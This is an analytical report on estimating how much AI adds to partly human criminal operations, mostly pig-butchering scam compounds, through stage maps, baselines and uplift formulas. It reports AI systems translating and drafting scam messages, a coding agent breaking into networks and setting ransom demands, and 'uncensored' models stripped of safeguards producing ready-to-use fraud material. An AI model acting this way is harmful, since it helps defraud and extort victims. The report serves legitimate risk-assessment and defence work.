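# Estimating what AI adds to criminal operations run partly by people, stage by stage

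## What is being estimated, and why a single figure for AI misuse misleads

Many criminal operations now use artificial intelligence for part of their work and people for the rest. Fraud gangs use language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to write and translate messages, and hackers use them to study targets and write code. Estimating what the AI adds means comparing the harm an operation does with the harm the same criminals would have done without AI. AI companies need these estimates to decide whether to release a model, and regulators need them to set limits on risk. The estimates are hard to make because the AI usually does only some of the steps and criminals don't disclose their failures or costs.

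### One scam, four stages

Romance-baiting, or pig butchering, is a scam in which the scammer builds a friendship or romance with a victim by text, then steers them into a fake investment. Much of it is run from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. Traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, from southern India, to a compound in Myanmar, where he posed online as Ella, a 28-year-old woman from Singapore. He was instructed to make each victim fall in love within four days, according to ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), which carried an investigation by the Associated Press and the documentary programme FRONTLINE. In one month he targeted some 50,000 people. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100, using software built with American AI models.

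A scam of this type opens with a lure, often a text that seems to have been sent to the wrong number. Screening comes next: the worker asks about job, family and investments, and the team drops people with little money or too many doubts. Trust-building follows and can last days or months. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders of these operations, and all 34 they asked about AI reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to translate, polish the tone of messages and draft replies from the chat so far. Once the victim trusts the persona, the worker hands them over to a senior specialist for the last stage, extraction. The specialist brings the victim onto a fake trading platform, lets early "profits" appear and presses for larger sums. Insiders consistently described extraction as too important to leave to a machine.

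In a hybrid operation like this, AI does some stages, or parts of them, and people do the rest. Even handoffs between people can be made through AI products. The research group C4ADS (2026) examined one software suite sold to scammers that combines AI-generated replies with a system for tracking targets and passing them from one scammer to another.

### Baseline and uplift

An estimate starts from a threat model, a description of one plausible path to harm. It specifies the criminals, the AI capability they use, what they do with it and the expected damage. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the task in much the same way. "Criminals use AI for fraud" is too vague to be a threat model, but "A compound of 300 people uses a chatbot to translate its trust-building messages into Spanish" is specific enough to put numbers on.

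The path divides into stages, each with its own input, output and success rate. The input to trust-building, for example, is people who have passed screening, and the output is people ready to hear about an investment. The success rate, or conversion rate, is the share of people who pass from one stage to the next.

The baseline is what the same criminals would achieve without the AI in question. They are seldom amateurs. Scam compounds had scripts, playbooks and training in manipulation, so the fair comparison for an AI-drafted love letter is a scripted one that a trained worker pastes in.

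Uplift is the change that access to AI causes, relative to that baseline, either in one stage's output or in total harm. Organizations use the word differently, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists some of these uses. The research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI. The UK's AI Security Institute ties it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. The paper also notes that "uplift" implies an improvement, though an effect can be zero or negative. Estimates have to allow for such effects, since a tool that misleads its user or slows the work down can leave a criminal worse off.

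### Three kinds of uplift, and cost

AI can increase harm in different ways, which need different measurements. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds nine risk models of cyberattacks and separates three kinds of uplift.

Volume uplift is the increase in attempts with AI. Murray and colleagues multiply the number of criminals by the attempts each one makes in a year, then divide the figure with AI by the figure at baseline. The ratio therefore includes both new criminals and additional attempts by existing ones. For example, AI-drafted replies let a worker keep up several conversations at once, which some compounds were piloting when Gressel and colleagues did their interviews.

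Efficacy uplift is an increase in the success rate per attempt, measured as the probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it. For example, of every hundred people in conversation with a scammer, AI might raise the number who agree to a first investment from twenty to thirty.

Target uplift means access to richer or better-defended victims. For example, a worker with little schooling might use a chatbot to write like an upper-class professional and hold a surgeon's interest. Murray and colleagues found no simple formula for target uplift, so they compared pairs of scenarios, such as the same class of ransomware gang (criminals who lock a victim's files and demand payment) attacking small firms and large ones.

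A fourth quantity is cost per attempt, which falls, for example, when a compound no longer pays an interpreter for each new language. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main danger of advanced AI in hacking is a collapse in the cost of stages that used to be slow, expensive or highly skilled. It proposes tracking these costs as economists track inflation, by re-measuring the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks as models improve. But a cheaper attempt does no harm by itself. If the gang sends the same messages to the same people, its victims lose the same amount and the gang keeps more of it. The saving adds harm when it pays for more attempts or draws in new criminals. The volume figure already counts that effect, so an estimate that adds both counts it twice.

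### From capability to harm

A capability is something a model can do under test. In early 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues had an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash attempt 50 hacking challenges, and it solved 11. Later models do far better on such tests, but none of these scores measures harm. A risk assessment covers what could go wrong, how often it will happen and how bad it will be. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that a benchmark identifies what could go wrong but only partly shows how often it will happen, because it doesn't measure whether criminals will want to use the capability. It also doesn't measure how bad the harm would be.

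A real AI capability may add little to a criminal operation if the stage it helps is not the bottleneck, the stage that holds the operation back. Lukošiūtė and Swanda examined counts of phishing, the sending of fake messages to steal passwords or money, which seemed an obvious use for ChatGPT when it appeared in November 2022. They conclude that writing the email was probably not the bottleneck, though they allow that criminals may simply have been slow to take up the tools. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry group, saw a slow climb until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. Losing free domains seems to have mattered more to phishers than gaining a tool that writes fluently. The figures end before the models of 2025 and 2026,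 so they are better evidence for the general point about bottlenecks than for the present state of phishing.

Or people may already do the work cheaply. Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff in one compound division worked on the text-heavy early stages, which AI could largely take over. Their insiders still named cost as the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked labour was cheaper than paying for model access. This was true in 2024 and 2025, and prices have been falling. As long as labour remains cheaper, a model that could fully replace a worker can still change nothing, because operators have no reason to switch.

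Extra work at a later stage can also cancel out a gain at an earlier one. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's 2012 argument that scammers write obviously suspicious emails on purpose, so that only the most credulous people answer. On that view, a more convincing email could hurt the scammer, because more people who will never pay would reply, and somebody would have to spend hours identifying them.

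### Two results on the same crime

Two recent studies that cover romance scams appear to contradict each other. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models with fixed series of questions about romance scams, impersonating company executives and identity theft, from planning through to scaling up. An AI grader scored the answers on six-level scales that the team had developed with law-enforcement experts. On the scale for ready-to-use material, 88.5% of answers fell in the bottom two levels, meaning a refusal or generic information. The team concluded that the models gave "relatively minimal uplift". Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers text for a week with two partners, a person and an AI agent, without telling them that one was an AI. When each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless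 app at the end, 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human.

The studies measured different things, and neither result, that AI adds almost nothing or that it multiplies success by two and a half, establishes how much AI adds to romance scams. Mai and colleagues tested what a model will tell someone who asks for help with a crime. No scammer used the answers or sent them to a victim, and the comparison with an ordinary web search relied on experts' judgement of what a search would turn up. In the terms used above, the study measured capability and willingness to help, and uplift has to be inferred from that. Gressel and colleagues tested one stage, with a small group and a harmless request. They also compared an AI alone with a person alone, while the typical compound worker is a person using AI.

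The average of 88.5% also hides the difference between models that refuse and models that comply, and a criminal can choose which to use. Among "uncensored" models, retrained to remove their safeguards, 22.5% of answers reached the level of ready-to-use material or above, against 5.6% across all models. The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary of the same study for general readers, therefore identifies safety training, rather than capability, as what determines the risk. That seems right for requests that sound criminal, but it applies less to the compounds, where workers mostly want a friendly message translated or reworded, and such a message looks innocent on its own.

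### The question in symbols

For a romance-baiting operation over a year, write N for the number of people it contacts, c₁ to c₄ for the conversion rates of lure, screening, trust-building and extraction, and L for the average loss of a victim who pays. Harm is then

H = N × c₁ × c₂ × c₃ × c₄ × L

and the harm that AI adds is

ΔH = H(with AI) − H(baseline).

Volume uplift raises N, efficacy uplift raises the conversion rates, and target uplift mainly raises L. Murray and colleagues use the same structure for cyberattacks, multiplying the number of criminals by the attempts per criminal, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

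The effect of AI at one stage depends on the rest of the chain. In an invented example, a compound contacts 100,000 people and 2% reply. Screening keeps a tenth of those, or 200 people. A tenth of the 200 come to trust the persona, and half of these pay $40,000 each, so ten victims lose $400,000 in total. Now suppose a test finds that AI doubles the reply rate. That same result could lead to three different outcomes. If every later rate holds, the loss also doubles. If the workers can manage only 200 long conversations, they can't use the extra replies and ΔH is close to zero. If the screeners use the longer list to choose a wealthier 200, L rises, and the better lure produces target uplift.

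ΔH is a difference in money, while most published uplift figures are ratios. In Murray and colleagues' models, phishing by amateurs shows the largest relative uplift from the AI of late 2025, but a large multiple of a small baseline can add less money than a small multiple of a large one. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now. A measure in dollars also omits harms such as captivity. If a compound replaced its captive workers with software, it might take more from its victims while holding fewer people by force, and a dollar figure would not reflect the drop in captivity.

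### The order of work

Murray and colleagues proceed in six steps, from choosing scenarios to combining experts' estimates by simulation. A hybrid operation also needs direct trials wherever they are possible, a look at costs and a comparison with recorded losses. The work then runs in this order:

1. Map the operation into stages, with what enters and leaves each.
2. Fix the baseline, after finding out where the criminals already use AI.
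3. Measure the change at any stage where an ethical trial is possible.
4. Elicit estimates from specialists, with their uncertainty, for the other stages.
5. Combine the changes into one distribution for ΔH, allowing for bottlenecks.
6. Cost each automated stage against the labour it would replace, to judge whether criminals will adopt it.
7. Check the result against losses that victims, police and banks have recorded.
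8. Use the estimate to decide where to intervene.

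## Dividing an operation into stages

A stage map shows the steps of a criminal operation, from the first preparations to collecting the money. Researchers need to draw the map before they measure anything, because they can't test a step, or ask an expert for its success rate, until they have defined where it begins and ends. Criminologists and security engineers have methods for drawing such maps, but these were developed to prevent crime rather than to measure what AI adds, so they need some adapting.

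### Drawing the boundaries

The map should start from one particular crime. *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*, by the criminologist Derek Cornish (1994), proposed describing crimes as scripts, an idea from cognitive science. People who eat out follow a restaurant script: they enter, wait for a table, read the menu, order, eat, pay and leave. Offenders have routines too, and Cornish advised building a crime script from a single instance, then adding others that resemble it. "Robbery" is too general for a script, since mugging subway passengers has its own setting, victims and ways of going wrong. "Online fraud" would also be too general, because romance-baiting takes weeks of friendly conversation while a fake tax demand relies on haste and threats.

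The analyst next lists everything that happens, in order, using whatever accounts exist. These accounts have gaps. Cornish noted that police paid more attention to how thieves disguise stolen cars, which matters for detection, than to information that might prevent the thefts. The remedy was a general template that runs from preparation and entry, through the main act, to the aftermath and exit. If the analyst has nothing to write under "preparation", evidence is missing for that stage.

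Three questions then decide whether a possible boundary stays on the map:

- Do other people take over the work at this point?
- Could somebody count how many cases reach this point and how many get past it?
- Could the step fail by itself, while the steps around it go well?

Two steps are separate stages only if the cases passing from one to the next can be counted and each step can fail separately. Without a count, we can't estimate a conversion rate, and a step that succeeds or fails only together with its neighbour has no rate of its own. The work doesn't have to change hands between stages, because one worker can do two quite different jobs. A handoff is still the best clue to where a boundary lies, since people who pass work to each other need some rule for when it is ready.

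The count at each stage has to be possible in principle, even if only the gang could make it, as is usually the case for scams. *Victim as a Service* (2025), which presents a system for engaging with scammers, reports that its team knew of no public or private repository of scam transcripts. To make counting possible, each stage should end with an event that an outsider would recognize, such as a reply or a payment. "The victim feels trust" is a poor ending because two observers could date it weeks apart.

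### Scripts, chains and catalogues

Cornish's scripts suit hybrid operations because they include the people, places and equipment that each step needs. Complex crimes often have different people in different scenes. Cornish's example is "ringing", the theft and disguise of cars for resale, whose five main scenes are theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal. If a gang has two ways of doing each, there are 2⁵ = 32 routes to the same result, though only a few become routine. AI might improve the usual route or make another one practical, and a map with a single route would miss the second effect. Scripts also help defenders. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guidance for police, has a car-theft script based on Cornish's work that lists a countermeasure beside each step, such as an attendant at the car-park exit.

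A script built from interviews may be tidier than the crime, but researchers can check it against recordings where they exist. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIPTMIND*, labelled scammers' utterances by intention in 571 Korean phone scams in which the caller posed as a prosecutor. They then measured how much more often each intention followed another than it would by chance. A large surplus suggests a script, and a small one suggests improvisation. *An analysis of scam baiting calls* (2023) used a statistical model to find the stages in calls where people posed as victims to waste scammers' time. The calls had a similar structure across most types of scam: greeting, problem, instructions, and an attempt to get money. But some of the apparent back-and-forth may have come from the baiters, who had a reason to change the subject when the scammer asked for payment. Recordings like these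 can establish the order of the stages but not conversion rates for real victims, because they weren't drawn as a sample of all the calls a gang makes.

For intrusions, the usual starting point is the cyberattack chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Rodriguez and colleagues describe its seven stages: reconnaissance (studying the target), weaponization (preparing the attack), delivery, exploitation (using a weakness to get in), installation, command and control (directing the compromised machine from outside) and actions on objectives. Because the stages have a fixed order, the chain is easy to turn into a series of conversion rates. However, the last stage is too broad for estimating harm, since it covers everything the attacker came to do. In a ransomware attack, that means finding the valuable files, locking them, bargaining with the victim and collecting the payment. Each of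 these steps can fail separately, so the last stage needs to be divided further.

ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour kept by the American non-profit MITRE, is much more detailed. It groups techniques, the ways attackers do things, under tactics, the goals they serve. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October list 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part that covers company networks. Tactics aren't stages because, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they have no order and a single intrusion may not include all of them. MITRE also changes its tactics. In April 2026 it split "defense evasion" into "stealth" and "defense impairment", according to its *Updates* (2026) for that month. Anybody comparing estimates from before and after such a change has to check that the categories still match, so a stage map should also carry a version and a date.

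In April 2026, MITRE published a similar catalogue for fraud, the Fight Fraud Framework (F3). Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron (2026), in *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3*, explain that ATT&CK didn't cover how fraudsters prepare accounts, manipulate transactions and extract value. F3 therefore adds two tactics, positioning and monetization, to five that it shares with ATT&CK. It fits romance-baiting only in part. Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework (MITRE F3)*, include a technique only if the institution can see its effects during the incident, and the first release covers fraud as banks experience it. A bank sees the transfer but not the six weeks of good-morning messages that led to it, which is when scammers use AI most.

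A crime script is therefore the better base for the map. The attack chain can supply the order of steps in an intrusion, and ATT&CK and F3 work best as checklists of what might happen within a stage.

### The interviews behind the romance-baiting map

The fullest evidence on how compounds divide the work comes from Gressel and colleagues (preprint 2025; USENIX Security 2026), who interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. They reached the insiders through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, and took only people who were physically safe and well enough to talk. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. The victims came from a Chinese peer-support group.

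For safety, the interviewers took notes instead of recording. The team kept interviewing until new interviews brought no substantially new themes. Two researchers separately labelled the same set of interviews by theme and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence that the two researchers interpreted the notes similarly, but not that the insiders' accounts were accurate.

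The sample's more important limit for a stage map is that most of these people worked on the early stages of the scam and never saw the end. One said they didn't know how the money was taken, because they handed the account to another team once the relationship was fairly stable. The study's findings on extraction must therefore rest largely on the 30 senior insiders, some of whom were smugglers or launderers rather than scammers.

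For one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, the team combined floorplans sketched by trafficking victims with staffing data that the division's own personnel staff confirmed. About 260 people (87%) worked on first contact and trust-building. The remaining 40 or so (13%) handled extraction, management, laundering and technical systems, so the 13% overstates the labour that goes into extraction.

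The 87% is the best-known number from the study, and it is easy to misuse. It describes one division, while the same team identified more than 500 suspected compound sites in four countries. It is also a share of headcount rather than cost. An insider said pay and privileges rose with rank, but the study gives no pay scale. If, for illustration, a senior employee cost the gang ten times as much as a front-line worker, the 87% would account for only 40% of the wage bill. Headcount is also no basis for dividing the takings between the groups, because the scam earns nothing if either group stops work.

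### Applying the tests

Gressel and colleagues divide the scam into three stages, which they call hook, line and sinker. Screening happens during the hook and the early part of the line. It deserves its own stage because a person can reply eagerly and still be too poor or too skeptical to pursue, and because the scammers make a definite decision about whether to continue. This makes four stages, with the following boundaries.

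| Boundary | Event that marks it | Do other people take over? | How the earlier stage can fail alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lure to screening | The person replies | Sometimes: in some compounds bots send the greetings and workers answer the replies | The message goes unanswered |
| Screening to trust-building | The team decides to continue | Often not: the same low-level staff do both | The person replies but has little money or too many doubts |
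| Trust-building to extraction | The worker passes the victim to a senior specialist | Yes | The person stays in touch for a while but never trusts the persona |
| Extraction to laundering | The victim pays | Yes | The victim trusts the persona but won't invest |

The handover between trust-building and extraction is the clearest boundary in the scam. In the study's coding, 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic hand-offs, but the event that triggers them varies. The worker who transferred accounts once a relationship was stable passed victims on before they had agreed to anything. Another insider said that the manager took over after the victim had agreed to invest. The second rule makes trust-building look harder and extraction look easier, though the victims may have behaved the same way. Comparing conversion rates from two compounds therefore requires knowing which rule each one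 used.

The tests also remove boundaries between stages. In Gressel and colleagues' diagram of the scam, trust-building includes daily conversation, emotional support, shared interests, credibility and displays of wealth. One worker may do all of these in one evening's chat. Nobody could count how many victims move from shared interests to emotional support, so all five belong in a single stage.

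Older models of romance fraud divide it into different stages because most of them follow the victim's experience. *Tainted Love* (2023), a review of this research, identifies a model by Whitty as the most cited. Its five stages are the ideal profile, grooming, the "sting" or request for money, sexual abuse, and the revelation that it was a scam. The model is useful for recognizing harm beyond the money lost. It is less useful for finding where AI is used, because it omits the work that victims never see, and the review notes that not every victim goes through every stage.

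### Where the insiders placed AI

The 34 insiders who reported using ChatGPT daily were those interviewed after the team added questions about AI in late 2024. Gressel and colleagues called a use "routine" if at least 75% of the 34 reported it (26 or more people) and "emerging" if fewer than 35% did (11 or fewer). Translation, polishing and reply drafting were routine, as was face-swapping software for the short video calls that reassure a suspicious victim. The emerging uses were pilots of AI-written variations on the opening message, shared libraries of chatbot instructions, and having one worker hold several AI-assisted conversations at once.

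Most routine AI use therefore occurs in the screening and trust-building conversations. The researchers also heard of automated greetings at the lure stage. Nobody described a trust-building stage that ran without people or a whole scam run by AI, and human specialists still handled extraction. The study's table of AI uses does not include deciding whom to pursue. Gangs may not have used AI for that decision, or the workers may not have known because their team, rather than the individual worker, made it.

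These shares of interviewees can't be converted into shares of compounds or messages, because several of the 34 may have worked in the same place, and someone who used ChatGPT every day may have used it for every message or for one in twenty. The answers are good evidence for which stages to examine first, but they provide little evidence of how much AI changed the results there, and they cover nothing after 2025.

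### The stages that support the scam

The four main stages follow a victim from first message to payment, and all of them depend on work that the victim doesn't see. Stage models often omit this work. One exception is a model by Andoh-Baidoo, summarized in *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026), which begins with recruiting and training the scammers, followed by small demands for money and larger ones. The summary calls the training of scammers "client grooming", but in Whitty's model grooming means winning the victim's trust, so a "grooming" rate from one model would not apply to the other.

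Recruiting and holding workers determines how many conversations a compound can run. *Characterizing Scam-Driven Human Trafficking Across Chinese Borders and Online Community Responses* (2026) analyses posts on the Chinese platform RedNote, in which survivors described prison-like buildings with cameras even in the showers. A contracted worker wrote that everything they earned went to the compound's own shops and entertainment. In Gressel and colleagues' interviews, one family had paid $40,000 to get a relative out. The compound thus makes money from its workers as well as from scam victims, and a formula that starts with the number of people contacted omits this income.

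Scammers also need accounts. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that bosses bought phone numbers and identities in bulk, and that an identity for a social-media or dating profile often cost $70 to $100. The supply of accounts can limit how many people the lure reaches. Suppose that a compound obtains 500 accounts a month and that each sends 200 messages before the platform closes it. The compound can contact at most 100,000 people a month, even if an AI writes openings ten times faster.

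The fake investment platform, by contrast, rarely limits the operation. One trafficking survivor had heard from a team leader that a ready-made copy cost a little over $200. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars each, so a coding assistant that halved the platform's price would make almost no difference to the gang. A more convincing platform could matter, but that gain would appear as a higher extraction rate.

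Laundering comes after the payment. It determines how much of the money the gang can keep and spend on further scams, but it doesn't increase the victim's loss. If a bank freezes a transfer in time, the victim may get some of the money back.

These supporting stages have no conversion rate per victim, so they belong on the map as side branches, each with a capacity and a cost, joined to the main stage they supply. Some also serve more than one operation. Cornish observed that many crime scripts share recruiting, laundering and secure premises. If AI helps a supplier who sells fake platforms to thirty compounds, the effect reaches all thirty, but a map of one compound shows only a small part of it.

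### Common faults

Some maps have stages too broad to show AI's effect. In the earlier example, a compound gets 2,000 replies from 100,000 messages and has time for only 200 long conversations. If AI doubles the replies, the rate for a single stage from first message to chosen victim stays at 0.2%, and AI appears to have had no effect. With separate stages, the reply rate rises from 2% to 4% and the screening rate falls from 10% to 5%, which suggests that the workers' time is the bottleneck.

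Very fine maps fail because nobody can give a sensible success rate for each of ATT&CK's 706 techniques and sub-techniques, and because errors build up when the rates are multiplied. If an expert overestimates every stage by 10%, the overall estimate is 46% too high with four stages (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46) and more than three times the correct value with twelve. Random errors partly cancel out, but an expert who overrates AI will probably do so at every stage.

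Loops cause trouble when the map shows them as straight lines. Cornish warned that scripts are not chains of scenes in an unchanging order, and extraction is a good example. After the early "profits", which the victim can sometimes really withdraw, the specialist presses for one deposit after another and later invents fees for getting the money out. Each payment can lead to another. If a victim who has just paid will pay again with probability r, and r stays the same each time, the expected number of payments is

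1 / (1 − r).

At r = 0.5, the average is two payments. If AI raised r to 0.6, the average would be 2.5, and if all payments were the same size, the average loss per paying victim would rise by 25%. The share of victims who pay at all would not change, so a map that recorded only that share would not show the increase. It is better to use one conversion rate for the first payment and include repeat payments in the average loss.

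The last common mistake is to count one success at two stages. This is easy to do when working from a catalogue, since Bergeron and colleagues allow one technique to appear under several tactics and cross-list many under defence evasion. In Rodriguez and colleagues' table of real AI misuse, reverse-engineering of security software appears under both reconnaissance and the later break-in. Trial results can also be counted twice. The app request at the end of Gressel and colleagues' seven-day experiment could count as the end of trust-building or the start of extraction, and an estimator who entered its ratio of about 2.6 at both stages would multiply the estimated harm by 6.5.

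A simple check catches many of these errors. If each stage takes exactly what the previous one puts out, then

(replies / contacts) × (people kept / replies) × (handovers / people kept) × (payers / handovers) = payers / contacts,

because every intermediate count appears once above the line and once below it. With 100,000 contacts, 2,000 replies, 200 people kept, 20 handovers and 10 payers, both sides come to one in 10,000. If they differ, some stage is counting people who never entered it, or counting somebody twice.

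## Finding out where AI is already used and choosing the baseline

Estimating what criminals would achieve without a given AI requires knowing what they use now. For scam compounds, the evidence comes from leaked files, software sold to scammers, AI companies' reports on banned accounts, and interviews with insiders. All of it suggests that the compounds use AI daily, mostly to translate and draft messages. There is much less evidence about how they would manage without AI.

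### Leaked files and scam software

The June 2026 investigation by the Associated Press (AP) and FRONTLINE drew on tens of thousands of leaked files, videos and photos, and on interviews with 58 victims and three dozen current and former scammers. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, the man who posed as Ella, smuggled out his work records. *US tech powers global scam industry* (AP, 2026) reports that his roughly 50,000 targets came from at least 17 countries and included a tailor in Kurdistan, a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a port officer in Argentina. Koorimannil's native language is Malayalam, so he presumably relied on translation software to communicate with most of them.

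Most of the 50,000 people probably got an opening message and little else. He chatted with a hundred-odd people on a typical shift, which would come to only about 3,000 a month even if they had all been new every day. The 50,000 figure therefore belongs to the lure stage, and the number he chatted with belongs to screening and trust-building.

Neither number measures uplift, because there is no record of what Koorimannil would have done without the software. Comparing him with another worker doesn't help much either. A Kenyan survivor interviewed for Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used 'to Help Scammers Do Their Thing'* (2025) approached dozens of American estate agents a week, posing as a wealthy investor. (Reuters could confirm his rescue but not every detail of his account.) Koorimannil's monthly total was more than a hundred times larger, yet both men worked in operations that used AI. The gap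 probably reflects the kind of scam, since Koorimannil's compound sent greetings to almost anybody, while the Kenyan man's picked people from a particular profession.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1588* places Koorimannil at a compound called Tai Chang and identifies his software as KT, one of two suites that C4ADS studied for the investigation. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), the C4ADS report on both suites, describes how C4ADS downloaded selected tools and examined their code to find out which AI models they call. KT connects to accounts on 14 messaging and social platforms and translates chats in over 100 languages. It can also translate saved chats into Chinese so that supervisors can follow what their workers write. A role-play chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, stores facts about a profession and suggests replies that fit it.

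The other suite, 007TG, closed in December 2025. It drafted replies, tracked targets, and included a program that monitored workers' screens and wrote reports on their performance. That program could call more than 20 American, French and Chinese models and model providers.

Code is good evidence of what a program can do, but it doesn't show how often people use a feature or whether it makes money. C4ADS could inspect only part of the code, and encryption hid which models 007TG's main messaging program used. Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* points out that the software also has legitimate uses, so not every sale means a scam. Scammers who bought these tools took in tens of millions of dollars, but that total includes whatever they would have earned without them.

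Koorimannil's records cover only one worker at one compound for one month. Survivors can describe front-line work in detail, but they rarely see the later stages. A worker who presses a "translate" button may also not know which company's model produced the text. The AP also analysed more than 200,000 connections made by devices at four compounds. These show which internet companies carried the traffic, but the AP's *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* cautions that they can't establish what the scammers were doing online.

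### Banned accounts

AI companies can see the requests themselves, which the other sources mostly miss. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a network, apparently in Cambodia, whose operators worked mainly in Chinese. They used ChatGPT most often to translate chats to and from Japanese or English, and sometimes to write a reply in a particular tone, such as a flirty young woman's. Accounts in OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025) translated between Urdu and English, and the operation in OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) wrote in six languages, including Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. By October 2025, OpenAI had concluded in *Scam operations* (2025) that most of these networks were fitting AI into old methods rather than inventing new ones.

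Scammers also use AI to run their compounds. One centre, probably in Myanmar, used ChatGPT to organize schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) covers a network probably based in or around Poipet, a Cambodian border city. Its members used AI to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and visas, keep records of workers' debts, salary deductions and fines, and translate messages between staff. Scam victims see none of this work, so an estimate based only on their chats with scammers would miss it.

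The most automated scam in these reports is "Date Bait", a fake dating agency aimed at Indonesian men. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how paid advertisements led the men to a chatbot that posed as a receptionist and sent them on to Telegram. There, people using ChatGPT worked alongside further automation until a "mentor" took over and pressed for increasingly large payments. Date Bait automated much of the lure and some of the trust-building, but it still used people to get the money. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, told the Associated Press that scams may soon need no human scammers.

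OpenAI also judged that AI-generated content was not, by itself, the decisive factor in how well the operations in that report did. In one political influence campaign, some posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same AI-written batch drew almost none, and the popularity of the account that posted them seemed to matter more. This evidence is limited because the campaign wasn't a scam and because AI wrote every post in the batch. The comparison shows that other things affect success, but it can't show how the posts would have done if a person had written them.

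An AI company sees criminal use only in the accounts it catches on its own service, and it doesn't see what happens in messaging apps or bank transfers. The scammers' inputs suggested that the Date Bait scam was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify either claim. Many operations also use several models. WPTV reported that some Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to adjust a phishing program that would ultimately run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, where OpenAI couldn't have observed it.

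Middlemen hide still more AI use. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), from the maker of the Claude models, describes a Telegram bot marketed to romance scammers that offered several companies' models and had over 10,000 monthly users. A count of banned accounts would be a very poor guide to how many scammers use such a service.

### A different division of labour in extortion and employment fraud

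In the compounds, AI mostly prepares messages that a person then sends, but hackers have handed over much more of the work. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one criminal had used its coding agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer, in a data-theft campaign that may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month. The agent searched for ways in, helped break into networks, sorted the stolen data and calculated how much ransom to demand. The demands ranged from $75,000 to over $500,000. Setting the ransom and wording the threat are part of extraction, the stage that scam compounds reserve for senior staff.

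A year later this pattern was common among the cases Anthropic chose to publish. In most of the hacking operations in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed what it had stolen. In one extortion case, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. Hacking may differ from romance-baiting in this respect because a computer shows at once whether a command has worked, while a scammer may need weeks to find out whether somebody trusts them.

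In North Korean employment fraud, operatives take remote jobs at foreign technology companies under false identities and send their salaries home. Anthropic found that about 80% of their use of Claude was consistent with doing the job, such as writing code and answering colleagues, while 10% was interview preparation. The fraud makes its money from the salaries, so much of the AI use occurs at the stage where the money comes in.

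Anthropic also concluded that these operatives couldn't write code or communicate professionally without AI. That may be right, since some asked very basic questions, but logs don't show what people could have done alone. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix every error may have forgotten how to fix them, or may just find the chatbot quicker.

These reports are better evidence of what AI can do for criminals than of its average effect. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. It defines uplift in the usual way and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an attack, but it observes only the attack with AI. Its comparison with an attack without AI rests on investigators' judgement that a similar campaign would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

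### Translation under four baselines

Four baselines are common: no AI at all, the tools available before a given model, the best open-weight substitute, and the human labour that would otherwise do the job. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, so anybody can run it on their own machines, where the developer can't ban them.

The choice of baseline can change the estimated uplift more than any measurement does. Suppose a compound with no Spanish speakers uses a newly released chatbot to translate its trust-building chats, and hands over 30 Spanish-speaking victims a month to its specialists. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how much the uplift can vary.

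| Baseline | What the compound would use instead | Handovers a month without the new model | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | A stock of messages translated in advance | 3 | 27 more (10 times as many) |
| Earlier tools | The translation software it had last year | 24 | 6 more (1.25 times) |
| Open-weight substitute | The best free model available today | 28 | 2 more (1.07 times) |
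| Human labour | Spanish-speaking workers | 20 | 10 more (1.5 times) |

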